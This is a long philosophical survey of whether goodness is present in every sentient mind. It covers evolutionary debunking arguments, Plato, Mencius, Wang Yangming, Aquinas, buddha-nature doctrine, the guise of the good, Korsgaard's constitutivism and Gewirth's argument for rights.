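Skarsaune's argument in *Darwin and Moral Realism* is based on pleasure and pain. Evolution made our ancestors enjoy nourishing food, sex, social standing and the welfare of their children, and people tend to think well of what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then many of the things people value are good because they are pleasant. On this account, evolution made certain things good by making them pleasant, and at the same time made people value them, rather than teaching people to recognise values that were already there. Skarsaune accepts that if pleasure is not usually good, nor pain usually bad, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, but he thinks a realist should accept that consequence.

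These replies show that Street was too quick to say that realists must choose the tracking account. (She would object that pleasure and pain involve evaluative attitudes, so Skarsaune's facts aren't independent enough. He thinks she is attacking a straw man, since realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never claimed that much independence.)

It is less clear whether the replies show that our moral beliefs are reliable. Hopster points out that cheating, stealing and free-riding can also help a creature survive, and that people can enjoy jokes at the expense of the helpless. A creature could have evolved to approve of all this, and assuming that survival or pleasure is good wouldn't show that the creature was wrong.

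Critics also object that the replies assume a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truth. They point out that creatures like us would be sure that survival is good whether it was or not. But people can't check their eyesight without using their eyes at some point either, so banning every such assumption would threaten much more than ethics. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* argues that the evolutionary facts count against realism only if its critics add philosophical assumptions of their own, and that these assumptions already contain the critics' conclusion.

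Other realists reject Street's premise. The belief that all human beings deserve respect, whatever group they belong to, spread widely only in recent history, and it doesn't obviously help anyone leave more descendants. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes believe a moral claim because they have seen good reasons for it, an explanation that mentions only evolution and culture leaves out something important, just as it would for a mathematician's belief in a theorem. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, denies that moral reflection is independent enough of evolution to defend moral knowledge in this way. Hopster thinks historians may be able to explain the spread of respect without any moral truths, and adds that if there is a moral truth here, people took a very long time to notice it.

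Skarsaune's reply helps a defender of presence because it could apply well beyond human beings. If pain is bad, any creature that feels pain and tries to avoid it responds to something bad. A mouse does this, and so might a machine that could suffer. But Skarsaune's assumption concerns only what is good or bad for the creature itself. A mouse that flees its own pain needn't respond to the pain of others, and most of morality is about how to treat others.

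### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Some realists defend moral facts by comparing them with facts about what people ought to believe. If people ought to believe what the evidence supports, whatever they want, then some requirements apply regardless of people's goals, and it is less strange to think that moral requirements do too. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument (2025)* defends a way of rejecting this argument and concludes that the argument gives people who already reject such requirements little reason to change their minds.

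In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that many moral claims are true independently of our minds and that we know many of them. He also answers Street's argument against realists like Boyd. Street imagines two communities that use "good" for two different natural properties, with nothing beyond their attitudes to show whose use is right. Williamson asks why this should stop either community from stating mind-independent truths. For example, British and American speakers use "robin" for different birds, and both can say true things about their own robins.

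In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) agrees with this answer but thinks it doesn't settle what to do, which is what people wanted from realism. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. The other community has its own notion, "ought-twin", and by that standard we ought-twin not to kill. A visitor who knew every fact about both standards would still have to choose between them. It doesn't help to tell her that she ought to follow "ought", because she also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane distinguishes this from the externalist's point about motivation, since the visitor may be willing to act but hasn't decided which standard to act on.

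A realist can reply that someone who knows what she ought to do has nothing left to ask. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" a question is one more fact, it will have a twin too, and if it is a commitment, the visitor needs more than knowledge. Many realists will probably still feel that the visitor answered her own question when she granted that she ought to kill the one. But if Clarke-Doane is right, a superintelligence could contain all of Universal Morality, see it with perfect clarity, and still have to decide whether to live by it.

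## How did older traditions explain a goodness that people fail to see?

Unlike Geddes in his post, older thinkers who believed in a hidden goodness usually explained how it got into people's minds, because they started from a view of what a soul or mind is. They disagreed about how much goodness is there, who has it, what hides it and how to uncover it, and some claimed much less than Geddes does.

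### Plato's geometry lesson

In Plato's *Meno* (1924, in Lamb's translation), a young aristocrat called Meno argues that nobody can search for what virtue is, because someone who already knows has no need to search and someone who doesn't know wouldn't recognise the answer. Socrates replies with a story that he credits to priests, priestesses and poets. In the story, the soul is immortal and has lived many times, so it has already learned everything, including what virtue is, and what people call learning is recollection.

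Meno asks for proof. Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says twice as long, but four-foot sides give an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates counts this as progress because the boy will now want to find out.

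Socrates then puts four copies of the square together to make a bigger one, and draws a diagonal across each copy so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of two square feet each, or eight in all. The boy agrees that the line they want is the diagonal of the original square. (Its length is 2√2 feet, about 2.83, which no fraction gives exactly. This may be why Socrates had told the boy that he could point to the line if he preferred not to count.)

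In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that the boy had true opinions in him all along and that the questions stirred them up "like a dream". Since nobody had taught the boy geometry in this life, Socrates concludes that his soul had the knowledge before he was born.

Many readers complain that Socrates does teach the boy, since he draws the diagonals himself and the boy mostly says yes. But the boy can see for himself that four halves, each with an area of two, make eight, and he would have been right to object if Socrates had said nine. He brings to the lesson an ability to check each step, which is much less than a stored answer and doesn't require an earlier life. Leibniz later praised the lesson but rejected the idea of an earlier life.

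The boy's two wrong answers also came from inside him, and he discovered they were wrong by counting squares. Someone who looks inside himself for virtue may find pity, loyalty and a wish for revenge, and it is much less clear how he could check which of these belong to virtue. Socrates never repeats the demonstration with virtue. He says he wouldn't insist on most of what he has said, only that people will be better, braver and less helpless if they believe they can find out what they don't know. That is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that the answer is already in them.

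Plato didn't think that every mind has something to recollect. In the *Phaedrus* (Fowler's translation, 1914), Socrates says that every human soul once saw the true realities, because otherwise it could not have entered a human body. This leaves room for souls that never saw them and live only as animals. Few people remember the realities adequately, since some souls saw them only briefly and others fell into bad company and forgot. Dominic Scott argues in *Recollection and Experience* that Plato used recollection to explain only the advanced learning of philosophers, not how ordinary people come to use ideas such as equality or beauty. If Scott is right, a bully's moment of guilt is not evidence of recollection.

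### The soul's eye in the Republic

In Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Shorey's translation), Socrates says that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake. He points out that many people would settle for seeming just, but nobody settles for what only seems good. A merchant may be content with an undeserved reputation for honesty, but not with medicine that only seems to work.

People have some sense that the good is real, Socrates says, but they can't say what it is. Most think that it is pleasure, yet they admit that some pleasures are bad. More refined people think that it is knowledge, and when someone asks them what the knowledge is about, they have to answer that it is about the good. Socrates declines to give a definition of his own and compares the good to the sun instead. So what Plato finds in every soul is a pursuit, and it leaves almost everything about morality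 open. A tyrant who murders his rivals pursues the good in this sense, because he thinks that he will be better off without them. (Later philosophers developed this idea into the doctrine that people desire things only "under the guise of the good".)

Socrates also says that the soul can already see but is facing the wrong way. Education turns it round rather than putting knowledge into it. Gluttony and similar pleasures drag its gaze downwards like lead weights. Socrates gives the example of clever criminals, who see very well whatever interests them. In such a soul, Plato writes, "the sharper its sight the more mischief it accomplishes". This contradicts the first half of Geddes's post, in which greater intelligence is enough to make goodness clearer.

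Near the end of the *Republic*, Socrates compares the soul to the sea-god Glaucus, who has so many shells, rocks and weeds stuck to him that he looks like a wild beast. Plato adds that the waves have also broken off and crushed parts of the god's original body. Scraping could remove what is stuck to him, but it could not restore those parts. If life damages souls this way as well as covering them, part of their goodness may be gone.

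### Mencius's sprouts

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, asked his readers to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He thought anyone would feel alarm and pity, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or their neighbours' praise. He called this feeling the sprout of benevolence. He believed everyone also has sprouts of righteousness, propriety and wisdom, just as everyone has four limbs.

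Mencius compared goodness to a sprout, which still has to grow. He told of a farmer who killed his seedlings by pulling on them to help them grow. He also described a mountain where people had cut down the trees and cattle had eaten the new shoots, so that those who saw it bare assumed it had never been wooded. In the same way, he said, people who see a man behave like a beast assume that he never had any goodness in him.

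Mencius was therefore a moral nativist, but he thought only part of morality is inborn. Ruth, the landlord, would presumably be alarmed if she saw a child about to fall into a well. On his view, she would have to cultivate that feeling before it extended to tenants she never sees.

### Zhu Xi and Wang Yangming

The Confucian philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) taught that everything has a principle, or *li*, which makes it what it is and determines how it ought to be. He thought that human nature contains this principle in full, but that most people's *qi*, the stuff that makes up their bodies and minds, is cloudy and obscures it. He compared principle to a pearl lying in muddy water. He thought that animals have it too, but that their coarser *qi* lets only a little of it show, such as in the affection of tigers for their young or the loyalty of ants to their ruler.

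This is very close to Geddes's theory, since Geddes also blames the physical make-up of a mind and includes animals. But Zhu Xi thought that to recover principle, people had to look for it in things and affairs as well as in themselves, by observing nature, reading the classics and reflecting on both. His teaching became the basis of China's civil service examinations, so candidates had to learn it.

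Wang Yangming (1472–1529), an official and military commander, at first admired Zhu Xi. According to a story retold in Oxford University Press' *Selections from the Writings of Wang Yangming*, he sat in a bamboo grove for seven days and nights trying to discover the principle of bamboo, but he failed and made himself ill. He later decided that he had been looking in the wrong place, because principle is in the mind.

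Wang called the goodness already in the mind *liangzhi*, usually translated as "innate knowledge" or "pure knowing". He took the word from Mencius, but unlike Mencius's sprouts, Wang's *liangzhi* doesn't have to grow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*, he thought that everyone has it without learning it, that it can never be lost, and that it judges perfectly once selfish desire is out of the way. He compared it to a mirror, which can reflect objects that have never been in front of it before. *Liangzhi* is an ability to respond rightly to whatever happens, rather than knowledge of facts about the world.

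Wang extended Mencius's example of the child at the well. People who pity the child also pity frightened animals on their way to slaughter and broken plants, and feel some regret even at smashed tiles. He thought this showed that everyone's mind naturally forms "one body" with the whole world. Greed, fear and anger can hide this unity so thoroughly that a man kills his own brothers. His remedy was to get rid of selfish desires, since "nothing can be added to this original nature from outside".

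Wang argued that wicked people still know right from wrong, because a man who has done all kinds of evil will try to hide it when he meets a gentleman. But this shows only that the man knows what the gentleman would think of him. A smuggler hides his cargo from customs officers even if he sees nothing wrong with smuggling.

When people asked Wang how someone could know that he ought to look after his parents and still not do it, he said that such a person doesn't yet know it in the full sense. *Conceptions of genuine knowledge in Wang Yangming* (Lederman, 2021) discusses Wang's comparison with a man whose nose is blocked, who sees something foul but isn't disgusted because he can't smell it. Lederman argues that Wang must have had two kinds of knowledge in mind. A cruel man still knows through his *liangzhi* that what he is doing is wrong, but he lacks "genuine knowledge", which only people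 who act on what they know can have. So although Wang thought that moral knowledge is complete in everyone, he didn't think that everyone has it in its best form.

### Can sincerity replace study?

Tiwald (2023), in *Coming to Terms with Wang Yangming's Strong Ethical Nativism*, uses "strong ethical nativism" for Wang's view that people become good mainly by relying on well-formed inborn capacities rather than by acquiring knowledge. If this is right, most wrongdoing comes from selfishness. One of Wang's students, Lin Yuanxu, found it hard to believe that someone could grasp a world full of stars, plants, animals and foreign peoples just by making his own mind sincere. Wang replied that he could, because the principles in all things are ultimately one, so a mind in order with itself is also in order with everything else.

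The scholar Chen Lai thinks that Wang overstated his case here, and that in more careful moments he treated sincerity only as the foundation for further study. Tiwald agrees that Wang left room for further study but thinks he gave it a very small role. In Wang's example, a devoted son will naturally start to think about how to keep his parents warm in winter, and can learn all he needs "in a day or two".

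Tiwald finds this plausible for heating a bedroom but not for much else. Writing a fair tax law may mean searching thousands of dull pages for loopholes, and nobody is born with the patience for that. An envoy trying to stop a genocide may have to bargain politely with the dictator who ordered it, against all her moral feelings. People also tend to condemn foreigners whose values disgust them. A defender of Wang could say that an unselfish person would be unsure what to think of them and would try to learn more. Tiwald replies that even if people did start out unsure, their inborn feelings would also have to guide each later step towards understanding, which he finds incredible.

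Tiwald thinks Wang is right about many everyday cases. A student who is about to plagiarise an essay usually knows that it is wrong, so asking about her motive may help more than giving her another argument. But Tiwald notes that she picked up this knowledge easily by growing up among people who value honesty, and wasn't born with it. If so, the feeling of having known something all along doesn't show that it is inborn.

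Another Confucian, Luo Qinshun, worried that if the mind is the standard, people will take whatever they feel as right. Wang could answer that only the mind's original state is the standard, and that a mind full of selfish desire is not in that state. But a man who is sure that his anger is righteous will also be sure that his mind is clear. Zhu Xi's insistence on study helps here because it lets the man check his anger against the classics, although he can misread them too.

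### Aquinas on what people cannot forget

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that everyone has a basic grasp of morality that nothing can destroy, but that it covers only the most general principles. He called the lasting knowledge of these principles *synderesis*. Question Sixteen of his *Disputed Questions on Truth* explains it by comparing people, who usually have to reason their way to truths, with angels, who know them at once. At its highest point, though, the human soul touches the angelic level and knows a few principles without reasoning. Aquinas thought people could be certain of their conclusions only if they were certain of the principles they started from.

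Aquinas held that *synderesis* is never mistaken, even in people who do terrible things. He considered the killers of the Apostles, who thought they were serving God. *Synderesis* gave them the true premise that people ought to worship God, but they reasoned from it using a false premise of their own, that killing the Apostles would please him. This explanation protects *synderesis* from every counterexample, but it shows how little *synderesis* can do alone, since the killers had it and it didn't stop them.

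In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas's question on *The Natural Law* sets out these principles. The most basic is that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. Others depend on natural human inclinations, including those to stay alive, bring up children, learn the truth about God and live with other people. Because law belongs to reason, a dog that feeds her puppies follows an inclination but doesn't have the law.

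In Article 4, Aquinas asks whether this law is the same for everyone. He answers that its first principles are, and that everyone knows them. The angles of a triangle also add up to two right angles for everyone, although not everyone knows it, but more specific practical rules can vary with the circumstances. People should usually return what someone has left with them for safekeeping, but not if the owner plans to use it to attack their country. People can also fail to know a rule that does apply to them, because passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition has corrupted their reason. As an example, Aquinas cites Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry.

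In Article 6, Aquinas asks whether the natural law can disappear from a person's heart. In an older translation, *Whether the law of nature can be abolished*, he answers that the general principles can "nowise be blotted out", although passion can stop someone from applying them on a particular occasion. Bad arguments, bad customs and corrupt habits can blot out the more specific rules. So for Aquinas, some moral knowledge can disappear and some can only be obscured. Leibniz later accused Locke of confusing the two.

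Aquinas also thought that part of morality was never inborn. He thought people discovered many good ways of acting by reasoning about what helps them live well, and that the Bible adds things that go beyond nature. His theory can easily explain why whole societies accept banditry, but it gives little reason to rely on the goodness in a bandit, because a bandit who knows that he should pursue good and avoid evil may still think that a successful raid is good.

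### Buddha-nature

Some scriptures of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch most common in China, Japan and Tibet, teach that every sentient being has buddha-nature. For Buddhists, sentient beings include animals, gods and ghosts as well as people, so this doctrine comes closer than the others to matching the scope of Geddes's claim.

But what is present includes more than morality. A buddha is someone who has awakened, which means they have seen through the illusion of a fixed self and are free of craving and rebirth. Buddhists expect a buddha to be compassionate and harmless, and treat ethical conduct as part of the path to awakening. Still, a list of all the correct moral judgments would leave out most of what they mean by awakening.

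Greed, hatred and delusion hide buddha-nature. Buddhists call these defilements "adventitious", meaning that they come from outside the mind's own nature, like guests in a house. The *Tathagatagarbha Sutra*, probably from the third century CE, illustrates this with nine comparisons. In some, the valuable thing is already complete, like gold dropped in filth or treasure under a poor family's house. In others, it still has to develop, like a mango seed or a future emperor in a destitute woman's womb.

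Later Buddhists disagreed about which kind of comparison to take literally. The *Ratnagotravibhaga*, an Indian treatise on buddha-nature, says there is nothing to remove from it and nothing to add, much like Wang's remark about human nature. A passage in the *Mahaparinirvana Sutra* makes a much weaker claim, that every being with a mind has buddha-nature because it will one day become a buddha. The passage compares this to a man with milk and curds at home, who may say yes when asked whether he has butter because he can certainly make some.

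Tibetan Buddhists had a similar dispute. Dolpopa, a fourteenth-century teacher, held that a buddha's qualities are fully present from the start. The Gelug school, to which the Dalai Lamas belong, identifies buddha-nature mainly with the mind's lack of any fixed nature, which allows it to become a buddha's mind. On that reading, buddha-nature is more a capacity to change than a pattern already in the mind.

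### The dispute over icchantikas

Some scriptures made an exception for *icchantikas*, people so hostile to the Buddha's teaching or so deep in desire that they have destroyed their own roots of goodness. The pilgrim Faxian's Chinese translation of the *Mahaparinirvana Sutra*, from early in the fifth century, said that all beings have buddha-nature except *icchantikas*. The monk Daosheng argued that they must have it too, since they are sentient beings. The monks of the southern capital expelled him for contradicting scripture. Daosheng's reputation recovered soon afterwards, when a longer translation reached the south and said that even *icchantikas* have buddha-nature.

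The argument continued in the seventh century, when followers of the translator Xuanzang taught that some beings lack the seeds of awakening and will never become buddhas. The Japanese monks Saicho and Tokuitsu argued about the same question for years in the early ninth century. Most East Asian Buddhists eventually sided with Daosheng.

Studying an *icchantika* probably couldn't have settled the matter. If he kept behaving badly, one side could say that very thick defilements hid his buddha-nature, and the other that he had none. If he reformed, the side that believed in exceptions could say that he had never been an *icchantika*. The monks relied on scripture instead, which doesn't help people who don't accept its authority.

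### Geddes beside the older views

| | What is present | In whom | How much of it | What hides it | How to uncover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato, *Meno* | Knowledge of everything, including virtue | Human souls | All of it | Forgetting | Questioning |
| Mencius | Feelings such as pity and shame | Human beings | The beginnings | Neglect and hardship | Patient cultivation |
| Wang | Knowledge of right and wrong | Human beings | All of it | Selfish desire | Making the mind sincere |
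| Aquinas | Principles of action | Human beings | The most general ones | Passion, bad arguments and bad customs | Reasoning, with help from scripture |
| Buddha-nature texts | Awakening, or the potential for it | All sentient beings, with disputed exceptions | All of it, or a seed | Greed, hatred and delusion | Ethical conduct, meditation and insight |
| Geddes | The concept of goodness | All sentient minds | All of it | The mind's own goals | Self-discipline and changes to the brain |

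Wang and the stronger buddha-nature texts come closest to Geddes on completeness, but Wang was talking about human beings, and the Buddhists were talking about awakening. Geddes attributes as much moral knowledge as Wang does to as many beings as the Buddhists do. Of the thinkers discussed here, only Zhu Xi comes close to claiming both. Someone who finds Geddes's claim too strong could adopt Aquinas's weaker position, but then a machine could have everything that position says is present and still see nothing wrong with banditry.

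Thinkers in Greece, China, India and medieval Europe all came to believe in a hidden goodness, but their agreement is less impressive than it may seem because they didn't all reach it independently. Zhu Xi and Wang both knew Chinese Buddhism well, and Aquinas took ideas from Augustine and Dionysius, two Christian writers whom Plato's followers had influenced. The traditions also relied on quite different views of the world, which can't all be right.

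These traditions give reasons why the same goodness should be in every mind. Plato held that souls saw the same realities before birth, Wang that a single principle runs through everything, and Aquinas that God made human reason. Many Buddhists hold that the mind's true nature is the same in every being. Geddes's 2004 post gives no such reason. In 2005, Geddes argued that the laws connecting thought with the physical brain must be the same for all sentient beings, and that cognition therefore has an objective core. But kind and cruel thoughts both obey those laws, so even if he is right, he would still have to show that the core has anything to do with goodness.

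Wang and the Buddhists can also explain why selfish desires only cover the mind, while kindness is part of it. They think these desires rest on a mistake about the boundary between oneself and everything else. The Indian philosopher Dharmakirti argued in the seventh century that insight can permanently remove the defilements, because they depend on an error that insight corrects. Geddes can't use this argument so easily, because he says that personal goals are arbitrary, and an arbitrary goal needn't involve a mistake. For example, a stamp collector could know everything about himself and about stamps and still want more stamps.

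## Does thinking or acting already commit a mind to morality?

The older traditions explained hidden goodness by where minds come from. Some philosophers instead argue that anyone who wants things, acts for reasons or thinks a problem through has already accepted part of morality, knowingly or not, which would include even the stamp collector.

People can be committed to a conclusion without thinking of it. Someone who believes that every shop in town shuts on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, is committed to the conclusion that the bakery is shut, but he may still set off to buy bread. So if these arguments succeed, morality is in a mind roughly as Leibniz thought arithmetic was, in the sense that the mind could work it out from what it already accepts. The arguments differ greatly in how much morality a mind could work out this way.

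### Wanting a saucer of mud

According to the doctrine of the guise of the good, which grew out of Plato's *Republic*, people want only what they see as good in some way. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known example in its favour. A man says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, answers that he just wants it. Anscombe thought the questioner would keep trying to find out what was desirable about the mud. If the man replied that philosophers have shown that people can want anything, and that he happens to want this, she thought he would be talking "fair nonsense".

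Tenenbaum (2013) notes in *Guise of the Good* that the example may be unfair, because people want to do things or want things to happen, and a saucer of mud is neither an action nor an event. But other examples, such as Warren Quinn's, avoid this problem. Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios, and doesn't do it to hear anything. We could predict that he will turn on the radios in a room full of them, but it is hard to say that he has any reason to, or even that he wants to.

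Anscombe allowed that people can be wrong about the things they want. But in a passage that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) discusses, she wrote that the good they have in mind must "really be one of the many forms of good". A man who wants mud because he thinks it cures arthritis is wrong about mud, but right that it is good to be free of pain. On her view, then, everyone who wants anything grasps at least one real good, which is a small step towards the presence claim.

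Michael Stocker objected in 1979 that what people want often differs from what they think is good. Someone with severe depression may agree that it would be good to see her friends but have no wish to see them. *Evaluation without Motivation* (Tenenbaum, 2009) discusses a similar condition, accidie, in which a person still values many things but has no motivation to pursue them. These cases count against the view that seeing something as good always makes people want it. But they are consistent with the basic doctrine, which is only that people don't want anything unless they see it as good.

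People who want something because it is bad more directly challenge the view that we act only when we see some value in what we do. Augustine wrote that when he stole pears as a boy, he "had no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything without seeing some value in it. His favourite counterexample is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had suggested that Satan might want evil for the sake of his liberty, because he refuses to submit. Velleman answers that this Satan is "rather sappy" because he still loves good things, such as liberty and glory.

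He also describes a man in such despair that he smashes his crockery. The man has given up on everything worthwhile, including feeling better, so that isn't why he does it. He would avoid smashing plates if it seemed like a good thing to do.

Velleman explains how such desires are possible by comparing them with beliefs. Belief aims at truth, so nobody can believe that she is five inches taller than she is, although she can imagine it. Velleman thinks desire aims only at what is attainable. People can wish that they had never been born, but they can't desire it, because it is too late. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, nobody could want something while thinking it worthless. In his comparison, a shopping list of what a family needs this week is a judgment about what to buy, but a list that someone writes for fun after buying a lottery ticket is not, even though both list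 things to get.

Defenders of the doctrine reply that a desire can make something look good to a person who doesn't believe it is. In Gary Watson's example, a man who is losing at squash feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face, but sees no value in doing so. Tenenbaum compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. The reply fits the squash player better than the man in despair, because if smashing plates looked good to the man in despair, even as an illusion, that would put him off smashing them.

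A later survey, also titled *The Guise of the Good* like Velleman's paper, describes other replies, which treat perverse actions as exceptions. Joseph Raz, for instance, thinks that Satan is drawn to being contrary and doesn't act for reasons. This may be enough for a theory of normal human action, but it doesn't help Geddes, whose claim covers every mind that has experiences, including a devil's.

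Even if all of Velleman's counterexamples fail, the doctrine isn't specifically about moral goodness. "Good" here can mean pleasant, useful, beautiful, the lesser of two evils or morally right. Tenenbaum says that psychopaths don't threaten the doctrine, because they can see plenty of good in what they do. Ruth, the landlord who turned off her tenants' heating, saw some good in saving money.

Critics have also objected, much as Locke did about "virtue", that the doctrine is false if it means that everyone pursues some definite good, such as pleasure or knowledge, and trivial if "good" just means whatever people pursue. Philip Clark tries to find something in between, such as the idea of a good life, which has a meaning of its own but lets people disagree about what such a life is like. That may well rescue the doctrine, but it doesn't show that pursuing the good commits anyone to morality,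 since a tyrant can also want a good life.

Animals and babies want things before they have any concept of good. Some defenders of the doctrine therefore say that a creature sees something as good through the way it wants it, without needing to think about goodness. On this view, a mouse that runs towards cheese sees the cheese as good just by wanting it. But the view fits mice only because it doesn't require a concept of goodness, so it doesn't support Geddes's claim that they have one. If the doctrine is true, every agent treats something as good, but an agent could treat stamps that way.

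### From Kant's law to Korsgaard's

Kant wanted a moral law that would bind every rational being, whatever its desires. One version, quoted in Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*, tells people always to treat humanity "as an end, never merely as a means". Kant used "humanity" to mean our rational nature, so the law would also protect rational beings who aren't human. Korsgaard, an American philosopher, has tried to show that anyone who acts has already accepted something like this law. Her theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that moral norms follow from what it is to be an agent.

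Korsgaard starts from the human ability to step back from a desire. A hungry animal goes after food, but a person can notice the hunger and ask whether it is a reason to eat. In one example, a lawyer finds a valid will that nobody else knows about. It takes a fortune away from medical research and gives it to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer feels that it would be wrong to destroy the will. But she has read Hume, and believes she feels this only because such acts usually do harm, which this one wouldn't. So she asks whether the feeling is really a reason, and decides to do what is most useful instead. But she can then ask whether usefulness is really a reason. Korsgaard thinks the questions stop only when the lawyer reaches a principle she can endorse as her own.

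Kant argued that a free will needs a law, because choosing for no reason isn't really choosing. But nothing outside the will can impose that law, or the will would not be free. So the only requirement left is that the will's principle be a law. Kant's categorical imperative requires just that, since it says to act only on a principle you could will as a law.

Korsgaard admits that having a law isn't yet morality. An egoist can make it his law to do whatever is best for his own life as a whole. Someone could even make it her law to do whatever she wants at the moment. Kant's argument so far gives neither of them a reason to change.

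Korsgaard then introduces the idea of a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as being a mother, a Catholic or someone's friend. These identities give people reasons. A woman who values herself as a teacher has a reason to prepare her lessons, and Ruth may have a reason to cut her costs because she values herself as a shrewd businesswoman. People can give up any one of these identities, but if they gave up all of them they would have no reasons left, and a creature that steps back from its desires can't act without reasons. People need these identities because they are human, so Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts on one must value her own humanity. She concludes that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true" (quoted in Philosophy News' *If you had no normative conception of your identity*).

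Korsgaard argues in *Valuing Our Humanity* that people show they value themselves when they treat things as worth having just because they care about them. A stamp collector, for instance, thinks his stamps are worth some trouble just because he likes them, which suggests that he thinks he matters.

But the collector may think that he matters and that nobody else does. Brown (2013) reports a widespread worry that Korsgaard hasn't shown why anyone must respect the humanity of others. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If a man is tormenting a stranger, the stranger can ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard thinks the man would dislike it and would also think that his tormentor had a reason to stop. Since that reason would come from his being human, and the stranger is human too, the man has the same reason to stop now.

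This is a good argument to use on most people, because they resent those who hurt them. A consistent egoist could answer that he would want his tormentor to stop, and would fight the tormentor, but wouldn't claim that he had any reason to stop. This way of thinking is unattractive, but Korsgaard needs it to be impossible, and I doubt anything in the nature of action rules it out.

Korsgaard, in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, part of a book in progress, argues that anything good must be good for some person or animal. She adds that people needn't promote everything that is good for someone. A steady aim and a steely heart are good for someone who hopes to earn his living as an assassin, but nobody ought to help him develop them. So a mind could know what is good for every creature and still have to find out which of those things it should bring about.

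If Korsgaard's whole argument is sound, every agent who can reflect must respect humanity in everyone. This is recognisably a moral requirement, though she says little about which particular duties follow from it. The argument leaves out minds that feel but can't reflect. On her account, a mouse has a good of its own and people have duties towards it, but the mouse has no moral law in it.

### Why not be a shmagent?

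*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) raises a problem for every theory of this kind. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without certain aims, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks those aims, and ask why he should be an agent instead. Similarly, anyone who breaks the rules of chess is no longer playing chess, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play it.

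Constitutivists often reply that people can quit chess but not agency. Anyone who asks why he should be an agent is looking for a reason, and looking for reasons is part of what agents do, so a shmagent who argues is already acting as an agent. But a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't quit either, and he may still have no reason to care about winning.

A better reply, from *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, is that agents can have reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Similarly, a couple may have had no reason to have a child, but once the baby is born, they have good reason to feed it. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein also thinks philosophers have overestimated the objection, and he denies that the authority of agency's norms depends on agency validating itself. A separate complaint, in his view, is that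 the aim of action may be too slim to settle many questions about what to do.

These replies may save constitutivism as a theory about agents, but they give less support to the presence claim, which is about every mind. A shmagent lacks the aims that make something an agent, but it might still have experiences. If it can feel pain and pursue food, it is a sentient mind with no commitment to morality, even if morality binds all agents.

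### Gewirth's argument from needs to rights

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to get from action to rights without assuming anything moral. In simplified form, his argument asks each agent to reason as follows:

1. I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to pursue it.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
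5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

The last line is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. He thought an agent who rejected it would contradict himself. The purpose in the first line can be anything, so the argument would apply to a murderer as much as to a nurse. "Good" in the second line means only that the agent values the purpose, not that it is morally good.

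Velleman's man in despair is a problem for that second line, since he acts but sees nothing good in what he does. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams thought that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". Still, Gewirth's argument could probably work for agents who care whether they get what they want, and most do.

Most of the controversy is about the move from the fourth line to the fifth. A right, in Gewirth's sense, puts a duty on other people. Suppose two castaways find one bottle of water that each needs to survive. Each will try hard to keep the other from drinking it, but neither has to think the other has a duty to leave it alone. Alasdair MacIntyre made this objection in 1981, arguing that claiming to need something is quite different from claiming a right to it.

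Gewirth replied that an agent can't be indifferent to whether others interfere. If I need freedom to do anything at all, I have to think that I ought to have it, and therefore that other people ought not to take it away. But "ought" may change its meaning during the argument. A burglar who needs darkness ought to wait until the street lamps go off, in the sense that waiting is sensible for him, but it doesn't follow that the council ought to turn the lamps off.

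### What the computer proof establishes

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) translated Gewirth's argument into a formal language and proved its conclusion in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. They used a logic of obligation and added a way to handle the word "I", which refers to whoever is reasoning through the argument.

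They proved two versions. In the weaker one, every agent can truly say, from its own standpoint, that it has a right to freedom and well-being. In the stronger one, every agent can truly say that all agents have this right. As Gewirth had insisted, the move from "I" to everyone needs no general moral rule about treating people equally.

To make the proof work, however, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated in that form. With these, the disputed step goes roughly like this:

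- My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so they ought to exist.
- If something ought to exist, it ought to be possible.
- My freedom and well-being are possible exactly when nobody interferes with them.
- So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them, which is what having a right to them means.

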